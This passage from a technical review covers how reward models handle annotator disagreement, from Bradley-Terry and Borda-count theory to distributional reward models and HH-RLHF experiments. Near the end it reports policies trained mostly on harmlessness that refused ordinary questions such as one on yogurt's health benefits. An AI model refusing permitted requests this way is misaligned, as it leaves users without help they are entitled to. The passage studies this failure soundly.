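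The taxonomy does not quite support that figure. Its error category covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators miss or consider less serious than others do. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread the task, clicked at random or had no preference. Two responses can also differ in length without that difference determining any annotator's choice.

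Inconsistency alone could produce many split votes. Suppose four people have identical tastes and each picks the better response 90% of the time. All four would agree on 66% of pairs (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) and disagree on the other 34%, which is not far below MultiPref's 39%. The strength of the votes is better evidence of real differences. In 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the opposite response. People who found the responses nearly equal would rarely vote this way.

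### How a Bradley-Terry reward model scores a split pair

A reward model could reflect disagreement by giving the two responses similar scores, so that its predicted probability stays near 50%. To test this, the researchers trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, once on majority votes and once on every individual vote. They then took the response each model scored higher and averaged the probability that the model assigned to it:

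| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority votes | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority votes | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Annotators firmly preferred each response | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

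On MultiPref, the models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident when annotators disagreed. They recognised ties to some extent, so they had learned something about when annotators have no preference, but little about when annotators disagree.

Training on all votes lowered the model's confidence by similar amounts on agreed and divided pairs, although it should have helped because it preserves the splits. One likely reason is that a reward model has to predict preferences on new pairs from their text. If longer answers usually win, the model learns to reward length and predicts a clear winner even when people disagree about length.

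*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in a widely used reward model. Three annotators looked at 150 pairs of responses from six datasets and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates for prompts with one correct answer, but 0.57 for prompts with several acceptable answers. Whether the two responses were paraphrases made almost no difference (0.63 against 0.64). The estimates are guesses about other people's preferences rather than actual votes, and only 44 prompts had a single correct answer.

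Padmakumar and colleagues then had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, and used the split to set a margin m between 0 (five votes each) and 1 (unanimous). The loss became −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which pushes the scores further apart when the simulated judges agree. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers and hardly changed for the others. But repeated answers from one language model are a weak substitute for judgments from many people, and the gain comes from only 106 pairs.

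### Using the strength of votes to predict disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* proposes a reward model that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. It treats the difference between two rewards as a normal distribution with

mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ s(A) s(B)

The correlation ρ accounts for the fact that someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, ρ is set to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as ties, differences of up to 1.5 in either direction as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to its share of the actual votes.

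The graded labels let the model distinguish indifference from division. Take two responses with equal means. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, half in each direction. A Bradley-Terry model would predict 50% in both cases. (Without ties, grades of strength or several votes per pair, the data may not determine the variances at all.)

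The researchers flagged divided pairs by comparing the gap between the means with the two standard deviations, using a weight they tuned on 500 other examples. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the Bradley-Terry models, they treated a smaller score gap as a sign of disagreement.

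| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model, choices only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over the five helpfulness scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

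The new model detects some disagreement without losing pairwise accuracy. The classifier detects disagreement better on HelpSteer2. It predicts the distribution of annotators' scores for a response, on a scale from 1 to 5, and classifies the response as divisive if it predicts both very low and very high scores.

Even the best result is weak, because the classifier ranks an agreed pair above a divided one about 35% of the time. On subsets of this size, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The new model is therefore only negligibly better than the earlier one at detecting disagreement on HelpSteer2 (0.582 against 0.573), although it is much more accurate.

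WildBench is a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' responses. The researchers used the classifier to rank its prompts by predicted disagreement and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied with a request and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six ambiguous cases, a model asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred another response in five. People may reasonably disagree about such cases, and *Diverging Preferences* recommends removing them from general tests of ability or scoring them separately.

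### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether there is always a preference to model. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They sort labels into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to respond.
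- People form a constructed preference on the spot, from whatever the wording or context brings to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when someone misunderstands the scale.
- A genuine preference stays similar over time and across equivalent questions.

A constructed preference still contains some information. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. But it should not learn the effects of wording and presentation order as if they were part of what people value.

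They propose four checks: showing people the same item in different sessions, rewording a question without changing its meaning, varying the order of the responses, and including several items that involve the same value. Large changes over time suggest non-attitudes. Sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order suggests that people are putting little effort into their answers. None of these checks would detect an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" while others read it as "emotionally supportive". Finding that difference requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

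Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM, where participants sometimes wrote the same prompt more than once. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated near-identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.9%. If four in five differences were below 15 points, the others would have to average about 60, but the average was only 35 among exact repeats that differed by at least 15.

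The researchers classified 25 of those 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The breakdown does not show how common each type is, because it includes only inconsistent cases. The classification also depended partly on the content, since the researchers counted a case as a non-attitude only if the exchange gave people no basis for a preference. PRISM's participants rated opening replies side by side, so some of the variation could be sensible comparison, as a greeting may deserve a higher score next to poor replies than next to better ones.

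A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, again on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

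Less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency can therefore bias an average as well as add noise to it. However, the upper limit of the scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

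### How often people repeat a choice

Ratings can shift even if a person would still choose the same response, so repeated comparisons give the most direct evidence. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is lower than one might expect, given that the researchers selected pairs with substantial differences and the prompts came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories.

People repeated "slightly better" choices less often than "much better" ones, so the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" label. But the 15-point gap between the two repeat rates has a standard error of about 11 points and only modestly supports that decision. The restriction also removes the comparisons people find closest, which makes the remaining task easier than predicting ordinary choices.

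Some judgements of text are much more stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then showed some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a more lenient test than making the same choice twice, since a one-point move on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie. People were also rating similarity rather than preference, so the result mainly shows that they can rate responses consistently on some tasks.

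*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their answer has been switched. Fifty participants chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In four of each participant's trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected.

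The experiment suggests that a convincing explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. This matters for Community Alignment, whose annotators explained many of their choices in writing. The experiment does not measure how often people would repeat a choice, because nobody made the same comparison twice.

Pairwise accuracy may not reveal inconsistent labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and a share e of all labels is then reversed at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

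e + (1 − 2e) × 0.8

With e = 0.3 this is 62%, and the fitted score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.49. A still gets the higher score, so accuracy on that pair stays the same. Wu observed this pattern after reversing labels in HH-RLHF. Reversing 10% of labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores halved with about 16% of labels reversed, and a larger model's gap halved with about 33% reversed.

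Reversing labels had a larger effect when the pairs were close. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps changed which response the small model scored higher in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. If people are least consistent about close pairs, as the repeat rates tentatively suggest, anyone who assumes that errors occur at random will underestimate their effect.

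### Differences in how people use a scale

People who rank responses identically may still use different parts of a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this by giving each person a slope and an offset:

rating = slope × reward + offset + error

The reward comes from one shared reward model. The offset is the person's typical rating, and the slope shows how much their rating rises when the reward rises by one unit. Ordinary regression can estimate both, but a person with few ratings gets unreliable values. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, therefore moves each estimate towards the population's value:

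adjusted value = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × population value, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. As people differ more widely or the person supplies more ratings, w rises from near 0 toward 1.

V for the offset is the residual variance divided by the number of ratings, n, provided the rewards are centred on the person's average. V for the slope is the residual variance divided by the product of n and the variance of the rewards given to the responses that the person rated. The slope is therefore less certain for a person who has rated only responses of similar quality.

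On PRISM, Raj estimated τ² as 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes, with a residual standard deviation of 23.5. For a hypothetical participant who rated 20 responses whose rewards have a variance of 1, V is 23.5² / 20 = 27.6 for both parameters.

| | Offset | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own estimate | 75 | 14 |
| Population value | 60 | 8 |
| Weight w | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Adjusted value | 72.1 | 10.9 |

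For a response with a reward 1 unit above the participant's average, the adjusted prediction is 72.1 + 10.9 = 83. The prediction would be 68 using the population values alone and 89 using only the participant's own estimates. With only five ratings, the weights would fall to 0.51 and 0.19, and the prediction would fall to 77.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants, using rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on everyone's choices. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the prediction errors, with extra weight on large ones.

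| Method | RMSE, in rating points |
|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate regression for each person | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS lowered the error by 8.58% compared with a single slope and offset. The reduction was 7.55% when the test used each person's later ratings and 5.88% when it held out whole conversations. Predictions became worse for 28.1% of participants. In a separate test with fewer ratings per person, the method beat the population values only once a person had supplied at least five ratings.

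Pairwise accuracy was 0.6834 with and without the personal adjustments. For one person's ratings of responses A and B,

predicted rating of A − predicted rating of B = slope × (reward of A − reward of B)

The offset cancels, and multiplying by a positive slope doesn't change the sign of the difference. The person's predicted favourite is therefore always the response that the shared reward model scored higher. This also holds for best-of-n sampling. Shrinkage does not guarantee a positive slope, but only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative one, and it was close to zero.

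Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone lowered the error by 7.46%, and adding the slopes contributed another 1.04 percentage points. In a control experiment, Raj shuffled the rewards so that they no longer matched the responses. The offsets still lowered the error, but the slopes helped only with the real rewards. A method that ignores the text can thus make most of the improvement by learning that some people give higher ratings than others. How much each adjustment contributes may depend on the dataset. On PluriHarms, adjusting either the offsets or the slopes alone made predictions worse, while adjusting both lowered the error by 9.66%.

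Offsets matter when a developer predicts ratings or averages them across people, but they don't affect which of two responses a person prefers. Accounting for slopes can improve the predicted probability of a choice. Raj reports that the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was near zero. He attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets cancel out of any such comparison.

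How annotators use the scale also affects how much disagreement researchers measure. HelpSteer2's annotators scored both responses in a pair, so subtracting one score from the other cancels their offsets but not their slopes. Someone who uses only scores from 2 to 4 will show fewer "significant" preferences than someone who uses the full range, even if they feel equally strongly. Demographic data would not correct for differences in scale use on PRISM. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, only gender had a statistically reliable association with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

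### Raters who differ in reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let people differ in reliability while keeping one reward for everyone. The probability that a person with characteristics x prefers A is

σ(k(x) × (r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator's reliability, k, depends on characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. If k is large, the annotator nearly always chooses the response with the higher reward. If k is zero, the choice is random, and if k is negative, the annotator tends to choose the response with the lower reward. Higher reliability can offset smaller reward differences, so Liu, Lu and Sun fix the coefficient of one characteristic. They then update the reward and the reliability coefficients in turn.

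They fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from the opening turns in PRISM. Estimated reliability was higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the reference group (a coefficient of 0.283) and for people somewhat familiar with language models (0.203). It was slightly lower for people who were unsure whether they had used one directly (−0.079). The 95% intervals extended only about 0.005 to 0.01 on each side of the estimates. They are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all pairs as independent, although each participant contributed many pairs and several pairs share the same responses.

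The word "reliability" may also be misleading. In a model with one shared reward, someone with consistent but unusual tastes often chooses the response with the lower reward. The model can represent this only as low or negative reliability. Older participants may have judged more consistently, or their tastes may have been closer to the average. Repeated comparisons could distinguish between these explanations.

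Liu, Lu and Sun also derive confidence intervals for the reward of a response, the difference between two rewards and the reliability coefficients. The intervals for a reward account for the error from estimating the shared reward with a limited number of comparisons. They rely on the reward being a weighted sum of known features and on the reliability model being correct. In simulations that met these assumptions, 95% intervals contained the true reward 92 to 95% of the time.

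The intervals measure epistemic uncertainty about an average score, not how much opinions vary between people. More data can therefore make them very narrow while the population remains just as divided.

In one example, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. Liu, Lu and Sun count this as a tie. The interval may be wider than necessary, because they add the variances of the two rewards as if the errors were independent. Both rewards come from the same estimated coefficients, so for similar responses much of the error should cancel. Two replies to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe differed more in reward, with an interval from 0.384 to 2.708, and the one with the higher reward counted as the winner. It gave a recipe with tequila instead of vodka, while the other drifted into an unrelated message about working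 together.

In best-of-n sampling, they also chose responses by the lower end of each interval, which penalises responses with uncertain rewards. A separate gold reward model gave the selected responses higher average scores in 17 of 20 comparisons across several versions of the method. For ordinary best-of-n sampling, the gains were between 0.7% and 2.2%. Because only one gold model scored the responses, the experiment cannot show whether people with minority tastes get better responses.

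## The helpful-harmless experiment: learning a distribution of scores

A Bradley-Terry reward model produces a single ranking even when annotators disagree, so training must combine their preferences by some rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified this rule, then trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response and tested them on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

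### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as any information that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive. They write the utility of a response as u(a, z), where a is the text and z is the hidden context. In a dataset from many annotators, z includes who made each choice. It can also be the instructions for the labelling task, a fact the annotator knew and the model did not, or a momentary lapse. If people choose the response with the higher utility, then

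P(A preferred to B) = share of contexts z in which u(A, z) > u(B, z)

with ties counting as half. The reward model has to fit these shares with one score per response.

The definition of hidden context covers both an annotator's inconsistency and a lasting difference in taste, so a method that detects it does not show which is present.

### Ranking by Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. The theorem assumes that annotators compare uniformly random pairs from a finite set, that data is unlimited, and that the model can give each response any score. It also assumes that training includes a small penalty on large scores, because the score of a response that always wins would otherwise grow without limit.

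Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a shorter proof that leaves out the penalty and allows any sampling distribution. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to every score is zero. For response A, this means

average over C of σ(r(A) − r(C)) = average over C of P(A preferred to C)

where C is a randomly sampled response. The right side is A's Borda count. The left side is an increasing function of r(A), and it is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry, and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF.

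Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and gain 1 unit of utility if the chatbot omits this information, while the other 20% gain 10 units if it includes it. Including it gives an average utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and omitting it gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But users prefer omission in 80% of comparisons, so its fitted score is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher. Best-of-n sampling between the two would always omit the information.

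If users rated each response instead, an ordinary least-squares fit would converge on the average utilities and favour including it. This works only if the ratings express utility on a common scale, which is doubtful because PRISM's participants used the slider so differently.

Borda count can depart from average utility even when every majority agrees with the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct this case with three responses:

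| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

The people who get only 1 from B are among those who get 0 from A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. But the reward model ranks B first and predicts that only 46% of people prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues explain that if several people judged each pair and the developer kept only the majority's choice, the fitted model would follow the Copeland rule. This rule ranks options by their number of majority wins, so it would put A first.

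A response's Borda count can also be written as its average percentile across people's individual rankings. A utility of 10 for A therefore counts no more than a utility of 2.1 if both put A above B and C. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not always consider this a fault, because giving full weight to extreme preferences would let a small group with very strong tastes determine the outcome.

### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

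In the table, B gains from being compared with C, which it beats more often than A does. If C made up less than a quarter of the sampled responses instead of a third, A would overtake B, even though nobody's preferences had changed. More data would not remove this effect.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how much each political group valued each answer option. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. These results were calculated from fitted utilities for survey answers, and such changes could be much more or less common for chatbot responses.

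Language models often generate several paraphrases of one answer, which has much the same effect as sampling that answer more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but it depends on how the developer measures similarity between texts.

### What comparisons cannot recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues identified one condition under which the learned ranking matches average utility. Hidden context must add random deviations to the average utilities that are independent and have the same distribution for every response, such as normal or uniform noise. The condition fails in the college example because information about grants matters far more to one group than to the other. It is also likely to fail whenever some responses are controversial and others are not.

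No other training method can solve the problem in general. Suppose the low-income students gained 3 from the information instead of 10. The average utility of including it would fall to 0.6, so omitting it would be better, but the comparisons would still split 80 to 20. An algorithm that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for people who always choose the response with the higher utility. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to continuous models of noisy choice, including Bradley-Terry. In these models, people with stronger preferences answer more consistently, but the pooled shares still do not determine the average utility.

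Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They let utilities range from 0 to 1 and used a parameter β for how reliably a difference in utility determines a choice. If each person makes one comparison, then for every method there is a population in which the best policy's average utility is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

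times what the method achieves. At β = 5, where someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, the factor is about 2.5. For Bradley-Terry training, the worst case grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to its square. If the policy must also stay close to a reference model, the worst case can grow exponentially. These bounds describe populations chosen to be as unfavourable as possible, so they do not estimate the loss in an ordinary dataset.

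Real reward models also depart from the theorem because they score all responses with the same parameters. Borda count never ranks one response below another when every annotator prefers the first, but Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a reward model that is linear in fixed features does.

### Incentives to misreport

Annotators can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Suppose five people judge every pair among three responses. Three of them rank A above B above C, and two rank B above A above C. A wins eight comparisons, B seven and C none, so A gets the highest score. If the two who favour B pretend to like A least, A's total falls to six and B has the highest score with seven.

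In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied methods that keep each labeller's data separate. For one existing method, they constructed a case in which a single strategic labeller makes the policy almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that if no labeller can gain by misreporting, the policy's average utility can be as low as 1/k of the best achievable, where k is the number of labellers. Both results are worst cases, and neither shows that labellers actually misreport.

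### Two distributional reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues respond to these limits by trying to detect the hidden context, z. Their distributional reward models estimate how a response's utility varies with z. This variation is a form of aleatoric uncertainty.

The mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. It treats the two utilities in a pair as independent draws from normal distributions, which gives the loss

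−ln Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the chosen response's mean is 1 higher than the rejected response's, the model predicts a 76% chance of that choice when both standard deviations are 1, and 59% when both are 3. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the loss unchanged, so the choices do not determine the scale of the scores.

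The categorical model assumes no particular shape. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten evenly spaced levels and outputs a probability p for each level. Its loss is

−ln [ Σ p(i | chosen) × p(j | rejected) × w(i, j) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of levels, and w is 1 if level i is higher than level j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The researchers also rewarded the model slightly for spreading its probabilities, which made training more stable.

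It takes many comparisons to show that a response has a wide distribution of scores. If a response wins about half its comparisons with poor responses and about half with excellent ones, a wide distribution fits better than a single middling score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with simulated alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equalled its number. At 0.8 and above, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore rises steadily across the whole range, but the Borda count drops from 0.9 for alternatives just below 0.8 to about 0.5 for those just above it. The standard model's scores followed the Borda count, and both distributional models gave wide distributions to alternatives above 0.8.

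To measure hidden context across a dataset, they use

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within each distribution)

If the mean scores have a variance of 4 across responses and the score distributions have an average variance of 1, r² is 0.8. Under the model, hidden context accounts for the remaining 20% of the variation.

### Results on HH-RLHF

Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in one part of HH-RLHF and the less harmful response in the other. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the combined human labels, the annotators' goal was not really hidden, because the models could infer it from the prompt. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

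The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. When they gave it the same goal as the human annotators, it agreed with them on 63% of pairs, which they describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators on this dataset. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as a standard reward model and as both distributional models. The r² values fell when they combined the two goals:

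| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, goal hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The fall in r² appears in both types of model, so it probably reflects the conflict between the goals. However, to know whether an r² value was low, a developer would need to compare it with the value from a similar dataset without the suspected hidden context. The categorical model has an r² of 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone, the same as the mean-and-variance model on the combined labels.

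The second test used 187 pairs of responses from ChatGPT and Claude to prompts intended to elicit harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The researchers counted how often each reward model gave the harmful response the higher score. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, which is pairwise accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

The risk-averse versions replaced the usual score with the 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of draws from the distribution fall below. For the mean-and-variance model, this is μ − 2.33s. A harmful response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would score −2.5, while a safe one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would rank higher, at −0.7.

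| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

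The risk-averse categorical model preferred the harmful response about half as often as the standard model did, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. Without risk aversion, the categorical model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model. The improvement therefore came from scoring responses by the low end of the learned distribution, since learning the distribution did not lower the rate by itself.

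The difference between 25.1% and 13.4% amounts to 22 of the 187 pairs. Its standard error is about 4 percentage points if the samples are treated as independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The mean-and-variance model's improvement from 25.1% to 20.3% is only nine pairs and could easily be due to chance. The results also give only one figure per model, so they don't show how much the figures vary across training runs.

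The experiment did not compare the distributional models with a standard model that gave extra weight to the harmlessness labels. Such a model might also have reached 13.4%, perhaps with a similar loss of helpfulness, because the model trained only on those labels almost never preferred the harmful response. A developer could weight the labels this way only if the dataset recorded the goal of each label, whereas the distributional models do not need that information.

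### From fixed pairs to a policy

Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing responses and did not train a policy, so they could not observe overoptimisation of the 1% quantile. Risk aversion also does not inherently favour safety. A needless refusal of an ordinary question is harmless but unhelpful, so it also does well on one goal and badly on the other. Risk aversion favours whichever response has the higher 1% quantile, which could be the refusal or the helpful answer.

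*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in policies trained with an ordinary reward model for HH-RLHF's harmlessness goal. When the training objective put most weight on harmlessness, the policies refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while another reward model penalised them. A test on fixed pairs would miss the problem unless the pairs included needless refusals. The study did not test the 1% quantile, so it is unknown whether risk aversion would reduce or worsen such refusals.

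The conflict in the experiment was also unusually strong. Relabelling made it impossible to infer from the prompt whether a label was based on helpfulness or harmlessness. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), which reuses the data, notes that in the original dataset the goal behind each label always matches the type of prompt. The 25.1% rate therefore does not show how often a reward model trained on the original human labels would prefer harmful responses.

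Two pooled labelling goals also differ from a divided population. Each goal had written instructions and accounted for a large share of the labels, whereas people's tastes overlap and a minority may be small. If two groups differ in utility by D, the standard deviation of utility is 0.5D when they are equal in size but 0.3D when one of them is 10% of the population. A smaller minority therefore leaves a weaker signal, even if its members feel just as strongly.

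### Retests with real and simulated disagreement

Results on votes from real annotators were weaker. In the *Diverging Preferences* tests on MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model trained only on choices was only slightly better than chance at detecting pairs that divided annotators, and it was far less accurate than a Bradley-Terry model. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* cites a 2025 study by Frick in which normally distributed rewards performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

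*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares learned distributions with annotators' ratings in HelpSteer2, using examples with high disagreement. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance along the rating scale that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. On one of the rated qualities, the new model's distance was 0.804, compared with 1.030 when every response was given the dataset's overall distribution of ratings. The learned distributions therefore contain information about disagreement on particular responses, though they remain far from the annotators' actual distributions.

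Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested distributional models in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They simulated two users of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. One user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, and the researchers removed pairs on which the two agreed. With GPT-2 as the base model, accuracy was 49.6% for the distributional model and 49.8% for Bradley-Terry. Both results are as expected, because a model that does not know whose preference it is predicting cannot do better than chance when two equally common users always disagree.

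Poddar and colleagues also trained policies on the distributional rewards, in simulated navigation and robotics tasks where users wanted different outcomes. In one task, a robot arm had to put an object where the user preferred. The policies could not adapt to the user and picked a location at random.

### Losing track of who holds which view

A distribution for each response records how opinions are spread, but it doesn't link the same person's opinions of different responses. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls this lost information "persistent annotator identity".

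Suppose there are two equally large groups and three actions. Actions A and B each give group 1 a utility of 1 and group 2 a utility of 0, while action C does the reverse. All three actions then have the same utility distribution, half at 0 and half at 1. Performing A and then B gives group 1 a total of 2 and group 2 a total of 0, while performing B and then C gives each group 1. A model that stores only the three distributions cannot distinguish the fair sequence from the unfair one.

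Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this does not matter when a language model gives a single response, because its risk depends only on its own distribution. But people ask a chatbot many questions, and if 20% of users dislike each answer, it matters whether they are the same people every time.

The missing connection also affects training on single pairs, because both distributional losses draw the utilities of the two responses independently, even though one person judges both. If half the annotators value response A at 0 and B at 1, and the other half value them at 8 and 9, everyone prefers B. Independent draws from the correct distributions would put B ahead only 75% of the time, so training would move the model away from those distributions to fit the unanimous choices.

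Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead keep a set of complete reward functions. They generate many random variations of a reward model's last layer, then repeatedly go through the recorded comparisons in random order. At each comparison, they discard the candidates that get it wrong, unless they all do. Different orders favour different candidates, so the surviving set can represent several conflicting views. On the test with harmful responses, the average of the set preferred the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs, and its helpfulness accuracy was 66.1%. Scoring by the 10th percentile of the set lowered the rate to 15.0%, about three pairs more than the risk-averse categorical model's 13.4%. Their figures for the distributional models are identical to those from 2023, so these figures are probably the original results and not a replication.

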